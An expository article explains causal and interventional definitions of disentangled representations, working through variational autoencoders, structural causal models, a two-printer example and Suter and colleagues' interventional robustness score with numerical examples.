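# Causal and interventional definitions of disentangled representations

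## Factors, latents and interventions: the background

In machine learning, a representation is a list of numbers that a program computes from raw data, such as an image, and that later programs use in place of that data. Researchers call a representation disentangled when each number stands for one underlying factor that varies in the data, such as an object's shape or colour. This idea has proved hard to define precisely. Causal and interventional definitions describe how the numbers should respond to a change made from outside. Roughly, if somebody alters only an object's colour, only the colour number should change.

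*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2019) motivates disentangled representations with a robot that learns several tasks from the same sensors. To grasp an object, the robot needs to know its shape and position, but not its colour. To point at all the red objects, it needs colour and position. If the representation encodes shape, position and colour separately, each task can use only the few numbers it needs, and the grasping model still works when the colours change.

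### Images, factors and latents

Photographs of 3D-printed objects will serve as a running example. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced a dataset of 1,036,800 images of a robot arm holding such objects. It has one image for every combination of six object shapes, six object colours, two object sizes, three background colours, three camera heights and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints.

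The true variables behind such images are the factors, written g = (g₁, g₂, …). Here we need only two, g₁ for shape and g₂ for colour. The camera and the laws of optics turn the factors into an observation x, and this true map is called the mixing function. Theorists usually assume that it is invertible, because if two settings of the factors gave the same photograph, nobody could recover the factors from it. To keep the map invertible, the builders of the robot dataset arranged the arm so that its joints never turn an object about an axis of symmetry, since all the objects look the same after certain rotations about those axes.

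An encoder maps the observation to a list of numbers z = (z₁, z₂, …), called the latents, and a generator (or decoder) maps latents back to an image. (Many papers also call the true factors latent variables, which often causes confusion.) The encoder has no access to g, so we should not expect it to put shape first and colour second, or to measure either in a particular unit. We hope only that each latent corresponds to one factor.

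Most experiments on disentanglement use a variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe as two coupled models, an encoder and a generator, usually both neural networks. For each image the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every latent. The program draws z from the Gaussian distribution with those means and spreads, and the generator turns z into a probability distribution over images. Training adjusts both networks to raise the quantity

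E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's Gaussian, and p(z) is a prior that the designer chooses in advance, usually a set of independent standard Gaussians. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction, and the second keeps the latents close to the prior. The whole expression never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability that the generator assigns to the image, so raising it tends to improve the fit to the data.

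That objective has no term for shape or colour. Suter and colleagues point out that adding any invertible scrambling of the latents after the encoder, and its inverse before the generator, leaves the reconstructions unchanged. Something else therefore has to favour latents that match the factors.

### Why independence does not pick out the factors

For some years, statistical independence was the main candidate for a criterion of disentanglement. The argument was that if shape and colour vary independently in the world, then latents that vary independently should represent shape and colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) compared six methods based on this idea in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. All six are variants of the variational autoencoder. The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a β greater than 1, which pulls the latents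 more strongly towards the independent prior. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation, the divergence between the joint distribution of the latents and the product of their marginal distributions. The two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariance matrix of the latents towards the identity.

A small calculation shows what is wrong with the argument. Take two factors on a continuous scale, say how elongated an object is (g₁) and its hue (g₂), and suppose that across the data they are independent standard Gaussians, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

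z₁ = (g₁ + g₂)/√2,  z₂ = (g₂ − g₁)/√2.

Each latent has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (E[g₂²] − E[g₁²])/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The pair (z₁, z₂) therefore has the same distribution as (g₁, g₂). This also follows from z₁² + z₂² = g₁² + g₂², since the density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on that sum. But neither latent corresponds to a single factor. Stretching the object by one unit with its hue held fixed raises z₁ by 0.71 and lowers z₂ by 0.71. A generator that first rotates (z₁, z₂) back to (g₁, g₂) draws the same photographs with the same frequencies as one that takes (g₁, g₂) directly, so no number of photographs can distinguish the two pairs.

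*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) restates the classical result that independence recovers linearly mixed factors, up to order and scale, if they are non-Gaussian, and that recovery fails if two of them are Gaussian. But photographs are not linear mixtures of shape and colour, and when the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is not enough to recover even non-Gaussian factors.

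Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the factors' distribution while making every output depend on every input. A method that uses only observations therefore cannot distinguish the true factors from a fully mixed version of them, so it cannot disentangle arbitrary datasets without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

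The proof uses the same idea as the 45-degree rotation. Each factor first goes through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and then through the inverse of the Gaussian one, which makes it a standard Gaussian. An orthogonal matrix with no zero entries rotates the factors, and the first two steps are then undone. The other steps act on one coordinate at a time, so all the mixing comes from the rotation, and the result has the same distribution as the original factors. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) uses the same construction to show that a prior with independent components never identifies the latents. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) shows that the β-VAE objective does not change when the latent space rotates, given the usual Gaussian prior and a Gaussian encoder. In its experiment on images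 of simple 2D shapes, raising β did not improve disentanglement.

In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress that the theorem covers arbitrary data, whereas real images may have structure that a suitable network is biased towards. But their experimental results were not encouraging. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, and the choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variance in the scores. Hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) and the random seed seemed to matter more. Good settings carried over from another dataset beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time, and they found no way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels for the true factors. These results are roughly what one would expect if the objective does not distinguish the factors from their rotations,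 although they could have other causes.

The extra information therefore has to come from something other than the distribution of x. Labels would provide it, and assumptions about the mixing function might. Interventions are another source. The rotated latents above account for every photograph, but if a technician turns only the hue dial, one true factor changes and both rotated latents change with it. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) distinguish causal variables from other descriptions of the same data as the variables on which interventions are defined.

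### Causal models and interventions

Reasoning about such changes requires a model of what would happen under them, which a probability distribution alone does not provide. The standard tool is the structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, with the noise terms independent of one another. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) write the equations as assignments, with := in place of =, because the causes determine the effect and changing the effect directly does not change the causes.

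Suter and colleagues mention a 3D-printing workshop in which some shapes come only in some colours because of the printers' limitations. In a milder version with made-up numbers, let c be the printer and let u₁ and u₂ be independent noise terms, uniform between 0 and 1.

- c := 1 or 0, with probability 0.5 each
- g₁ := round if u₁ < 0.1 + 0.8c, otherwise cubic
- g₂ := red if u₂ < 0.1 + 0.8c, otherwise blue
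- x := the photograph of an object with shape g₁ and colour g₂

Printer 1 thus makes an object round with probability 0.9 and, independently, red with probability 0.9. For printer 0, both probabilities are 0.1. Neither shape nor colour appears in the other's equation, so neither affects the other.

They are still dependent because the printer is a confounder, a common cause that makes two factors statistically dependent though neither affects the other. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and we cannot tell which from observations of the two quantities without further assumptions. Factors in real training data are often dependent in this way. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) give the example of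 foot length and body height in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest alone. Three versions matter for disentanglement.

A do-intervention, written do(g₁ = round), sets a variable to a fixed value so that its usual causes no longer affect it. In the workshop, the manager orders every object to be round, whichever printer makes it.

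A perfect intervention replaces the variable's mechanism with any mechanism that does not depend on the variable's causes. For example, the manager might roll a die for each object and print the object round if the die lands on one or two. A do-intervention is the special case in which the new mechanism always gives the same value.

A soft intervention, also called imperfect, changes how a variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence. If a technician recalibrates printer 1 to make round objects with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9 and leaves printer 0 unchanged, shape still depends on the printer, but less strongly.

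The meaning of "perfect" varies between papers. Schölkopf and colleagues reserve it for setting a variable to a constant, as does *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026). Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, use the wider sense, as do von Kügelgen and colleagues and *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026). The philosophers Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, make the same distinction but use the terms "structural" and "parametric". Their example of a structural intervention is a drug trial in which a coin flip determines who gets the treatment, regardless of age. Their example of a parametric one is adding $10,000 a year to people's incomes, which still leaves income dependent on education and family background. The most important difference here concerns confounding, because a structural intervention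 destroys any correlation that a common cause had produced between its target and other variables, while a parametric one does not.

### Two printers

As a numerical example, suppose the workshop prints 1,000 objects and the frequencies match the probabilities exactly. The first three rows below show the objects it prints without intervention, and the last three show those it prints when ordered to make everything round.

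| | Round, red | Round, blue | Cubic, red | Cubic, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer 1 | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Printer 0 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |
| Both | 410 | 90 | 90 | 410 |
| Printer 1, do(round) | 450 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Printer 0, do(round) | 50 | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, do(round) | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Left to itself, the workshop makes 500 round objects, of which 410 are red, so P(red | round) = 410/500 = 0.82. The same figure follows from Bayes' rule. Of the 500 round objects 450 came from printer 1, so P(printer 1 | round) = 0.9, and

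P(red | round) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Under the order, the equation for g₁ becomes g₁ := round and the other equations stay. Each printer still gets half the jobs, and each chooses colours as before:

P(red | do(round)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

This is P(red), the overall share of red objects. The two answers differ because someone who picks a round object off the shelf can infer that it probably came from printer 1, which favours red, while someone who orders a round object learns nothing about the printer. Suter and colleagues prove more generally that when the factors do not cause one another, intervening on one leaves the distribution of every other factor unchanged, even where conditioning on it would change that distribution.

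The manager's die gives the same result. Half of the round objects are red, because the die roll does not depend on the printer. Recalibrating printer 1 has a much smaller effect. The probability of a round object is now 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, the probability of a round red one is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.275, and P(red | round) is still about 0.79.

Suppose an encoder has a latent that is always 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, regardless of shape. In the workshop's ordinary photographs, this latent averages 0.82 over round objects and 0.18 over cubes, which makes it look like a fairly good shape detector. Under both do(round) and do(cubic), however, it averages 0.5. This second comparison shows that the latent doesn't respond to shape, because someone sets the shape and the change passes through the photograph and the encoder to the latents. Any definition built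 on such comparisons must first specify what should happen to each latent when someone changes a single factor from outside.

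## A data-generating process whose factors can be changed one at a time

Suppose the workshop's software chose each object's colour according to its shape. An order to make everything round would then change the colours too, and a latent that tracked colour would change with them even if the encoder had made no error. We need to know whether one factor can change without the others before we ask how latents should respond to such a change. Suter and colleagues address this first by defining disentanglement as a property of the process that produces the data, and then ask what an encoder does with that data. Earlier work had treated disentanglement as a property of the learned latents.

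### The definition

A process with factors g₁, …, g_K is disentangled, in their sense, if a structural causal model of this form describes it:

- c := u_c
- gᵢ := fᵢ(c, uᵢ), for i = 1, …, K
- x := f(g, u_x)

Here c is a list of confounders, and each fᵢ may depend on all, some or none of them. The noise terms u_c, u₁, …, u_K and u_x are mutually independent. The mixing function f may now include noise, such as grain in the photograph.

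No factor appears in another factor's equation, so no factor causes another. The confounders c do not appear in the equation for x, so they affect the photograph only through the factors. The workshop with two printers fits this model. If printer 1 also left faint ridges on everything it made, the printer would affect the photograph directly, which the model does not allow, but we could fix this by adding surface texture as a third factor. Software that picks colours by shape is harder to accommodate, because the equation for colour would then have to contain shape.

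Suter and colleagues call the factors "elementary ingredients". They assume that in practice there are far fewer confounders, such as a class label or the source of the data, than factors.

### What follows from the definition

The factors can be statistically dependent. In the workshop, 41% of objects are both round and red, where independence would give 25%. The factors are independent given the printer. For printer 1, the share is 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9. This holds generally because, with c fixed, each factor varies only through its own noise. The overall dependence is a problem for methods such as FactorVAE, which penalise dependence between latents. Shape and colour have a correlation of 0.64 in the workshop, so two latents that copied them exactly would have the same correlation and be penalised despite being correct.

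Observing x can make independent factors dependent. If the camera were replaced with a crude light meter that gives one point for a round object and one for a red object, a reading of 1 would mean that the object is either round and blue or cubic and red. Anyone who then learned its shape would also know its colour. This holds even for the objects from printer 1, whose shapes and colours are independent. Suter and colleagues list this as a general property, but it requires an observation that doesn't fully determine the factors. If the mixing function is invertible and free of noise, the photograph determines every factor and no dependence remains.

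The distribution p(x | g) does not change when the distribution of a factor changes. If the workshop starts making twice as many round objects, a red cube still looks the same. The factors also carry everything that the confounders could tell us about the photograph. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another,

I(x; g) = I(x; (g, c)) ≥ I(x; c).

Suter and colleagues see this as a reason to hope that an encoder with limited capacity will recover the factors and not the confounders. I think it justifies modest hope at best, since the latents rotated by 45 degrees carry exactly as much information about x as the factors do.

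Finally, as the manager's order illustrated, the factors do not respond to interventions on each other, because gⱼ does not appear in the equation for gᵢ:

p(gᵢ | do(gⱼ = a)) = p(gᵢ) for every value a and every i ≠ j.

### Predicting an intervention from ordinary data

With this model we can work out what photographs an intervention would produce even if nobody carries it out. Write g₋ⱼ for all the factors except gⱼ. By the ordinary rules of probability,

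p(x | do(gⱼ = a)) = Σ p(x | do(gⱼ = a), g₋ⱼ) · p(g₋ⱼ | do(gⱼ = a)),

where the sum runs over the possible values of g₋ⱼ (for continuous factors it becomes an integral). Both terms on the right still refer to the intervention, and we want to replace them with quantities from ordinary data.

We can first replace p(x | do(gⱼ = a), g₋ⱼ) with p(x | gⱼ = a, g₋ⱼ). Once all the factors have their values, x depends only on them and on u_x, so it doesn't matter whether gⱼ was set to a by an intervention or took that value through its usual process. This step would fail if the confounders affected x directly.

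The other replacement, p(g₋ⱼ) for p(g₋ⱼ | do(gⱼ = a)), is the one that needs the absence of arrows between factors. If gⱼ caused any of the others, setting it would change their distribution. Without such arrows we get the adjustment formula:

p(x | do(gⱼ = a)) = Σ p(x | gⱼ = a, g₋ⱼ) · p(g₋ⱼ).

Ordinary conditioning gives the same sum but with p(g₋ⱼ | gⱼ = a) as the weight, so the two agree when there is no confounding. They differ in the workshop, where, for round objects, conditioning gives red a weight of 0.82 and the formula gives it 0.5.

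Suter and colleagues use the formula to reweight photographs. Each photograph with gⱼ = a gets the weight 1/(N · p(gⱼ = a | g₋ⱼ)), where N is the size of the dataset. In a dataset of 1,000 photographs, suppose the probability of being round is 0.82 for red objects and 0.18 for blue ones. The 410 photographs of round red objects then get a weight of 1/820 each, and the 90 of round blue objects get 1/180 each. Each group has a total weight of 0.5, which matches its probability under do(round).

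An arrow from shape to colour can make the formula wrong. Suppose there is only one printer, half the objects are round and the rest are cubes, and the software makes round objects red with probability 0.9 and cubes red with probability 0.1. Half of all objects are then red, so the formula gives a probability of 0.5 that a photograph taken under do(round) shows a red object, when the true probability is 0.9. If the arrow ran from colour to shape instead, the formula would be right for do(round), because setting the shape would not change the colour, but wrong for do(red).

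The formula can be used without knowing c, which helps because nobody may have recorded which printer made each object. It does require the values of the factors for each photograph, so it is more useful for evaluating an encoder than for training one on unlabelled images. Every relevant combination of factors must also occur in the data. If no printer ever makes a round blue object, p(x | round, blue) cannot be estimated, and reweighting the data does not help. Suter and colleagues' own example has this problem, because its printers can make certain shapes only in some colours.

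To get from photographs to latents, we pass the photographs through the encoder:

p(z | do(gⱼ = a)) = ∫ q(z | x) p(x | do(gⱼ = a)) dx.

The interventional robustness score builds on this definition of the effect of an intervention on a representation. The intervention acts on a true factor. An experimenter who controls the objects could carry it out, but its effect can also be calculated from labelled data with the formula.

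### Independent mechanisms

Suter and colleagues present their definition as expressing the principle of independent causal mechanisms. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume that, for a single cause and effect, P(effect | cause) contains no information about P(cause), and that a change in either distribution gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In their example, species with different genomes may well share the same basic mechanism of splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin the messages copied from genes.

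The reverse conditional, P(cause | effect), depends on the distribution of the cause as well as on the mechanism, so it can change even when the mechanism does not. An encoder works in this reverse direction, from photograph to factors. If a dim photograph shows an object that is clearly round but whose colour is impossible to make out, the probability that the object is red is 0.82 in the ordinary workshop and 0.5 under the manager's order, although p(x | g) is the same in both. An encoder trained on photographs from the ordinary workshop may therefore learn a colour latent that responds to shape whenever the colour is hard to see.

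In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf and colleagues state the principle that, for any number of variables, the mechanisms neither influence nor give information about one another. The variables may still be dependent and may cause one another, as altitude affects temperature. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland may have different distributions of altitude, but the distribution of temperature given altitude should be nearly the same in both countries. Schölkopf and colleagues call P(altitude) · P(temperature | altitude) a "disentangled" factorisation. Under Suter and colleagues' definition, altitude and temperature could not both be factors of a disentangled process, so that definition requires more than independent mechanisms.

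The principle also allows any change to one of the equations to count as an intervention, including a change in its noise, whether or not an experimenter makes it. Going from Austrian to Swiss data, for example, changes the distribution of altitude much as an intervention would. The principle is an assumption about the world, and it can fail where design or evolution has tuned mechanisms to one another.

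### Factors that a learner can control

In reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by acting in an environment, the agent can change the factors itself. *Independently Controllable Features* (Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) proposed finding the factors by working out what the agent can control. A follow-up, *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), describes a factor as controllable if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) changes that factor and no other.

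The method trains an encoder and a generator together with one policy per latent. If an action changes the latents from z to z′, the selectivity of latent k is

E[ |z′ₖ − zₖ| / Σₘ |z′ₘ − zₘ| ].

The selectivity of latent k equals 1 when only that latent changes. Training raises the selectivity of each latent under its own policy while keeping the reconstructions accurate. With the 45-degree rotation, an action that raises hue by one unit changes each rotated latent by 0.71, so both have a selectivity of 0.5, whereas a latent equal to hue has a selectivity of 1. Selectivity under the agent's actions therefore distinguishes the rotated representation from the unrotated one.

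In the simplest experiment, four actions moved a 2 × 2 square around a grid of 12 × 12 pixels. The method learned latents that matched the square's horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary autoencoder, trained only to reconstruct its input, reconstructed the images well but did not separate the two coordinates. The method still worked when up to half of the chosen actions had no effect or were replaced with random ones. In another test, the agent could move two handwritten digits independently. Training for selectivity alone, with no reconstruction term, recovered all four coordinates but took longer.

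In these small environments, the agent controls almost everything that varies. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot disentangle the environment's own dynamics or the influence of other agents. *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (2018) shows that, in a scene with one controllable and one uncontrollable object, the method reconstructed only the controllable one. Suter and colleagues' definition does not have this restriction, because a factor can belong to the data-generating process even if no agent can control it.

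An action is also more like a soft intervention than a do-intervention. Moving the square to the right shifts it one step from wherever it was, so its new position still depends on its old one.

Some animal experiments raise a similar question about an agent's own actions. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) discusses rats that had learned to associate a light with both a noise and food. The rats searched for food less when they made the noise by pressing a lever than when it came by itself. One explanation is that they treated the press as an intervention, since a noise they made themselves is no evidence that the light came on. The light plays the same role as the printer in the workshop. The result fits this explanation but does not prove that rats can use interventions to bring about a particular effect.

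### Changing the latents instead

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, intervene on a trained generator. Write D for the generator and T for some transformation of its images, such as making the hair darker. They call T extrinsically disentangled if it amounts to changing a single latent:

T(D(z₁, …, zₖ, …)) = D(z₁, …, t(zₖ), …) for some function t.

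Two transformations are disentangled from each other if they change different latents z. To test this, an experimenter changes z and looks at the resulting image, without using the true factors g. Suter and colleagues describe their measure as a contribution to this notion, which Besserve and colleagues had defined but not used. However, their measure is based on how changing g affects z.

Besserve and colleagues point out a limitation of their definition. A generator normally draws its latents independently, so properties that depend on separate latents are independent in its images. In real faces, however, skin colour and hair colour are not independent. Likewise, a generator that reproduced the correct share of round red objects in the workshop could not have one independent latent for shape and another for colour. It could have latents for c, u₁ and u₂, which are independent, but changing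 the latent for c would affect both shape and colour.

Their remedy, intrinsic disentanglement, is to intervene on groups of units inside the network. These units can be dependent because they share inputs, but an experimenter can still change one group without changing the others. The procedure generates two images, copies the values of one group of units from the second run into the first, and runs the rest of the network to produce a new image. With BigGAN, a generator trained on a large collection of photographs, combining a koala and a teddy bear this way produced a teddy bear in a tree.

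### Factors that may cause one another

In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) drop the rule that no factor causes another. They look for "causally autonomous" variables, which one can intervene on separately, though intervening on one may still change others downstream. In their model, the factors affect each other and produce x linearly, and each intervention changes the mechanism of one factor. Their theorems concern when such interventions are enough to recover the factors.

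One of their examples is a cell whose factors include the concentrations of its proteins. A laboratory intervenes by adding small molecules, each of which is supposed to modify just one cellular mechanism. They do not expect every molecule to be so selective, and suggest filtering out those that are not.

Squires and colleagues' model allows one factor to cause another, as when protein A stimulates the production of protein B. Suter and colleagues' definition excludes this. The reverse holds for the workshop, where the factors have a hidden common cause. Suter and colleagues' definition allows this, but Squires and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the factors' noise terms are uncorrelated. A linear version of the workshop has g₁ := c + u₁ and g₂ := c + u₂, where c, u₁ and u₂ are independent with variance 1. Each factor then has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. A model without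 c could explain the correlation by an arrow from g₁ to g₂ with a coefficient of 1/2, but it would then predict that an intervention raising g₁ by one unit raises g₂ by half a unit. The true effect is zero, so data from that intervention would contradict the model.

Making c a third factor does not help. Squires and colleagues require a mixing matrix of full rank, so every factor must make its own contribution to x, but c affects x only through g₁ and g₂. The same problem arises in the example they use to introduce causal autonomy, the presence of a sink and a mirror in an image. Sinks and mirrors probably appear together because both belong in bathrooms, which makes the type of room a common cause. Their model can include this cause only if the type of room also affects the image in some other way, such as through the tiles.

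We can still test a representation in the protein case. If someone changes A while holding B at a chosen value, a correct latent for B should not change, even though A normally affects B. But this takes two interventions at once, and the adjustment formula would still give the wrong result for do(A) alone.

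## The interventional robustness score

Suter and colleagues proposed the interventional robustness score (IRS) to quantify the results of tests like the one on proteins A and B. It measures how far a latent moves when its own factor stays the same and the other factors change. A score of 1 means the latent does not move.

### Building the score

Take a latent z that is supposed to represent the factor gᵢ, and call the remaining factors, g₋ᵢ, the nuisance factors. An experimenter sets gᵢ to some value a, lets the nuisance factors vary as they usually do, and finds the mean of z. The experimenter then keeps gᵢ at a, sets the nuisance factors to particular values b, and finds the mean again. Suter and colleagues call the distance between the two means the post-interventional disagreement:

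PIDA(a, b) = |E[z | do(gᵢ = a)] − E[z | do(gᵢ = a, g₋ᵢ = b)]|.

There is one such number for every pair of a and b. The largest over all b is the worst shift that the nuisance factors can cause while gᵢ stays at a. Averaging these worst shifts over the values of gᵢ, weighted by how often each value occurs, gives the expected maximum disagreement:

EMPIDA = Σₐ p(gᵢ = a) · max_b PIDA(a, b).

This quantity depends on the units of z, which are arbitrary, since an encoder that doubled all its outputs would double it. To remove the units, we divide by the largest shift that occurs when no factor stays fixed:

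IRS = 1 − EMPIDA / max_g |E[z] − E[z | do(g)]|,

where do(g) sets every factor at once.

For example, in the workshop with two printers, shape is coded as 1 for round and 0 for cubic, colour is coded as 1 for red and 0 for blue, and an encoder has the latent z = shape + 0.5 × colour. Half of all objects are red, and an order to make everything round does not change that, so the mean of z under do(round) is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. If the manager also orders red, z is 1.5, and if the manager orders blue, z is 1, a shift of 0.25 from the mean in either case. The other rows of the table are calculated in the same way.

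| Set by the manager | Mean of z | z once the rest is set too | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 1.25 | 1.5 (red), 1 (blue) | 0.25 |
| Cubic | 0.25 | 0.5 (red), 0 (blue) | 0.25 |
| Red | 1 | 1.5 (round), 0.5 (cubic) | 0.5 |
| Blue | 0.5 | 1 (round), 0 (cubic) | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0.75 | between 0 and 1.5 | 0.75 |

The IRS of this latent is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 2/3 for shape and 1 − 0.5/0.75 = 1/3 for colour.

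Unsupervised training doesn't specify which latent should represent which factor, so Suter and colleagues calculate the IRS of each latent for every factor and take the highest as the latent's disentanglement score. Here the score is 2/3, and we would say that the latent mainly captures shape. To score a whole encoder, they average the scores of its latents, weighting each by the denominator of its IRS, so a latent that hardly responds to anything has little effect on the average.

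The example follows a simple rule. If a latent is a weighted sum of factors that all have the same range, each with its mean in the middle of that range, then the IRS for a factor is its share of the total weight, ignoring signs. For shape this is 1/(1 + 0.5). The rule also shows what the score does with the latents rotated by 45 degrees, which independence could not tell apart from the true factors. Each rotated latent gets 1/2 for both factors, while the unrotated ones get 1. (This assumes that the factors have a finite range. With true Gaussian factors there is no largest shift, and the score is undefined.)

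A latent can score 1 without recovering its factor in full. For example, the robot dataset has six object colours, but a latent that equals 1 for red objects and 0 for all others would still score 1 for colour.

The definition also works for groups of latents and factors if the absolute difference is replaced with a distance such as the Euclidean distance. For a robot that has to grasp objects, one could hold shape and weight fixed, vary colour, and measure how far the latents the robot relies on move. Varying only the factor that indicates where the data came from measures robustness to a change of source. Suter and colleagues suggest choosing the most predictive set of latents from those that pass some threshold of robustness.

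### Why the score uses interventions

Averaging z over the round objects already on the shelf is easier than working out what would happen under an order to make everything round, but in the workshop it gives a different answer. Of the round objects on the shelf, 82% are red, so their mean z is 1 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 1.41 instead of 1.25. The values for round red and round blue objects are still 1.5 and 1, because shape and colour determine z however they came about. The largest shift is now 1.41 − 1 = 0.41, and it is the same for cubes, so the score for shape falls from 2/3 to 1 − 0.41/0.75 ≈ 0.45.

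The encoder is the same, and the whole difference comes from the reference mean. On the shelf, this mean is close to the value for round red objects, so the round blue ones appear to deviate greatly. The problem is worse for colour, where the largest shift becomes 0.82 and the score drops to −0.09. An evaluation based on conditioning would therefore give the encoder a lower score because of the printers' habits.

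### Estimating the score from labelled photographs

If the data come from a disentangled process, as defined in the previous section, we can use the adjustment formula to estimate the effects of interventions without carrying them out. Suter and colleagues' algorithm takes as input a trained encoder and a set of photographs labeled with all the factors.

1. Encode every photograph, and count how often each combination of factor values occurs.
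2. Sort the photographs into groups by the value of the held factor, and sort each group into subgroups by the values of the nuisance factors.
3. For each group, compute the mean of z with the weights from the adjustment formula. For each subgroup, compute the mean of z within it.
4. Find the largest distance between a group's mean and the means of its subgroups, and average these distances over the groups, weighting each group by its share of the photographs.

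In the workshop, the weights yield the correct mean of 1.25 for round objects. Running the same procedure with nothing held fixed gives the denominator.

Each photograph belongs to one group and one subgroup, and the program can sort them in a few passes through the data, so running time grows in proportion to the number of photographs. The number of photographs needed is a bigger problem. The robot dataset needs more than a million images to show each combination of its seven factors once, and an eighth factor with ten values would multiply that by ten. Suter and colleagues acknowledge this growth but report that estimation usually works well when the held and nuisance groups contain one to three factors each.

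Missing combinations can make the result meaningless. Suppose the workshop makes only round red objects and cubic blue ones, 500 of each. The latent z = shape + 0.5 × colour is 1.5 for every round object and 0 for every cube. Each round photograph gets a weight of 1/1,000, so the group's weights add up to only 0.5 and its weighted mean is 0.75, although every photograph in the group has z = 1.5. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 corrects the mean for these photographs, but each group has only one subgroup, so no shift can appear. The latent then scores 1 for both shape and colour, even though it mixes them.

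Continuous factors are also difficult because the algorithm has to divide them into bins. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) tested several metrics on artificial latents whose exact relation to the factors was known. One test used eight independent factors, uniform between 0 and 1, and made each latent an exact copy of one factor. With 20,000 samples and ten bins per factor, the IRS was below 1. Two objects in the same bin can differ by up to 0.1 in the factor, and the algorithm attributes the resulting difference in z to nuisance factors. A rough calculation gives a score of about 0.9, since z can be up to 0.05 from the middle of its bin and up to 0.5 from its overall mean. Narrower bins would reduce the error but leave fewer samples in each.

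Carbonneau and colleagues also kept the eight perfect latents but labelled fewer factors. The IRS fell, although the representation had not changed. A latent that copies an unlabelled factor still varies when all the labelled ones are fixed, so it does not look robust for any factor. They consider this a serious limitation outside "academic toy problems", where it is hard to list all the factors, let alone measure them. Confounded data would add a second problem. If the printers also gave objects different textures and nobody recorded the texture, the weights could balance the colours of the round objects but not their textures, and the estimated mean for do(round) would be wrong for any latent that responds to texture.

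### The 2019 experiment

Suter and colleagues tried the score on dSprites, a set of artificial images of 2D objects that vary in shape, scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. The dataset contains every combination of these factors exactly once, without noise, so there is no confounding and the weights are unnecessary. They compared five models with ten latents each: a plain variational autoencoder (VAE) and four of the variants that aim for independent latents.

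They also calculated two older metrics. The feature importance metric trains random forests to predict each factor from the latents and checks whether each latent is useful for only one factor. The mutual information metric checks whether each latent shares information with only one factor. The last column of the table, informativeness, measures how accurately the forests predict the factors, whichever latents they use.

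| Model | IRS | Feature importance | Mutual information | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The β-TCVAE came first on IRS and last on feature importance, where the DIP-VAE did best. On mutual information, all five models scored within 0.06 of one another, and the plain VAE, which was last on IRS, came third.

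These results don't support a ranking of the methods, because one model of each type is too few to separate the effect of a method from that of its seed and settings. Suter and colleagues took the settings from the original publications without further tuning, and they say their aim was to study the learned latents, not to find the best method. The β-TCVAE had only a few active latents, and the three metrics average over inactive ones in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement. The β-TCVAE also had the lowest informativeness, so a model can get a high IRS while leaving out some of what the images contain.

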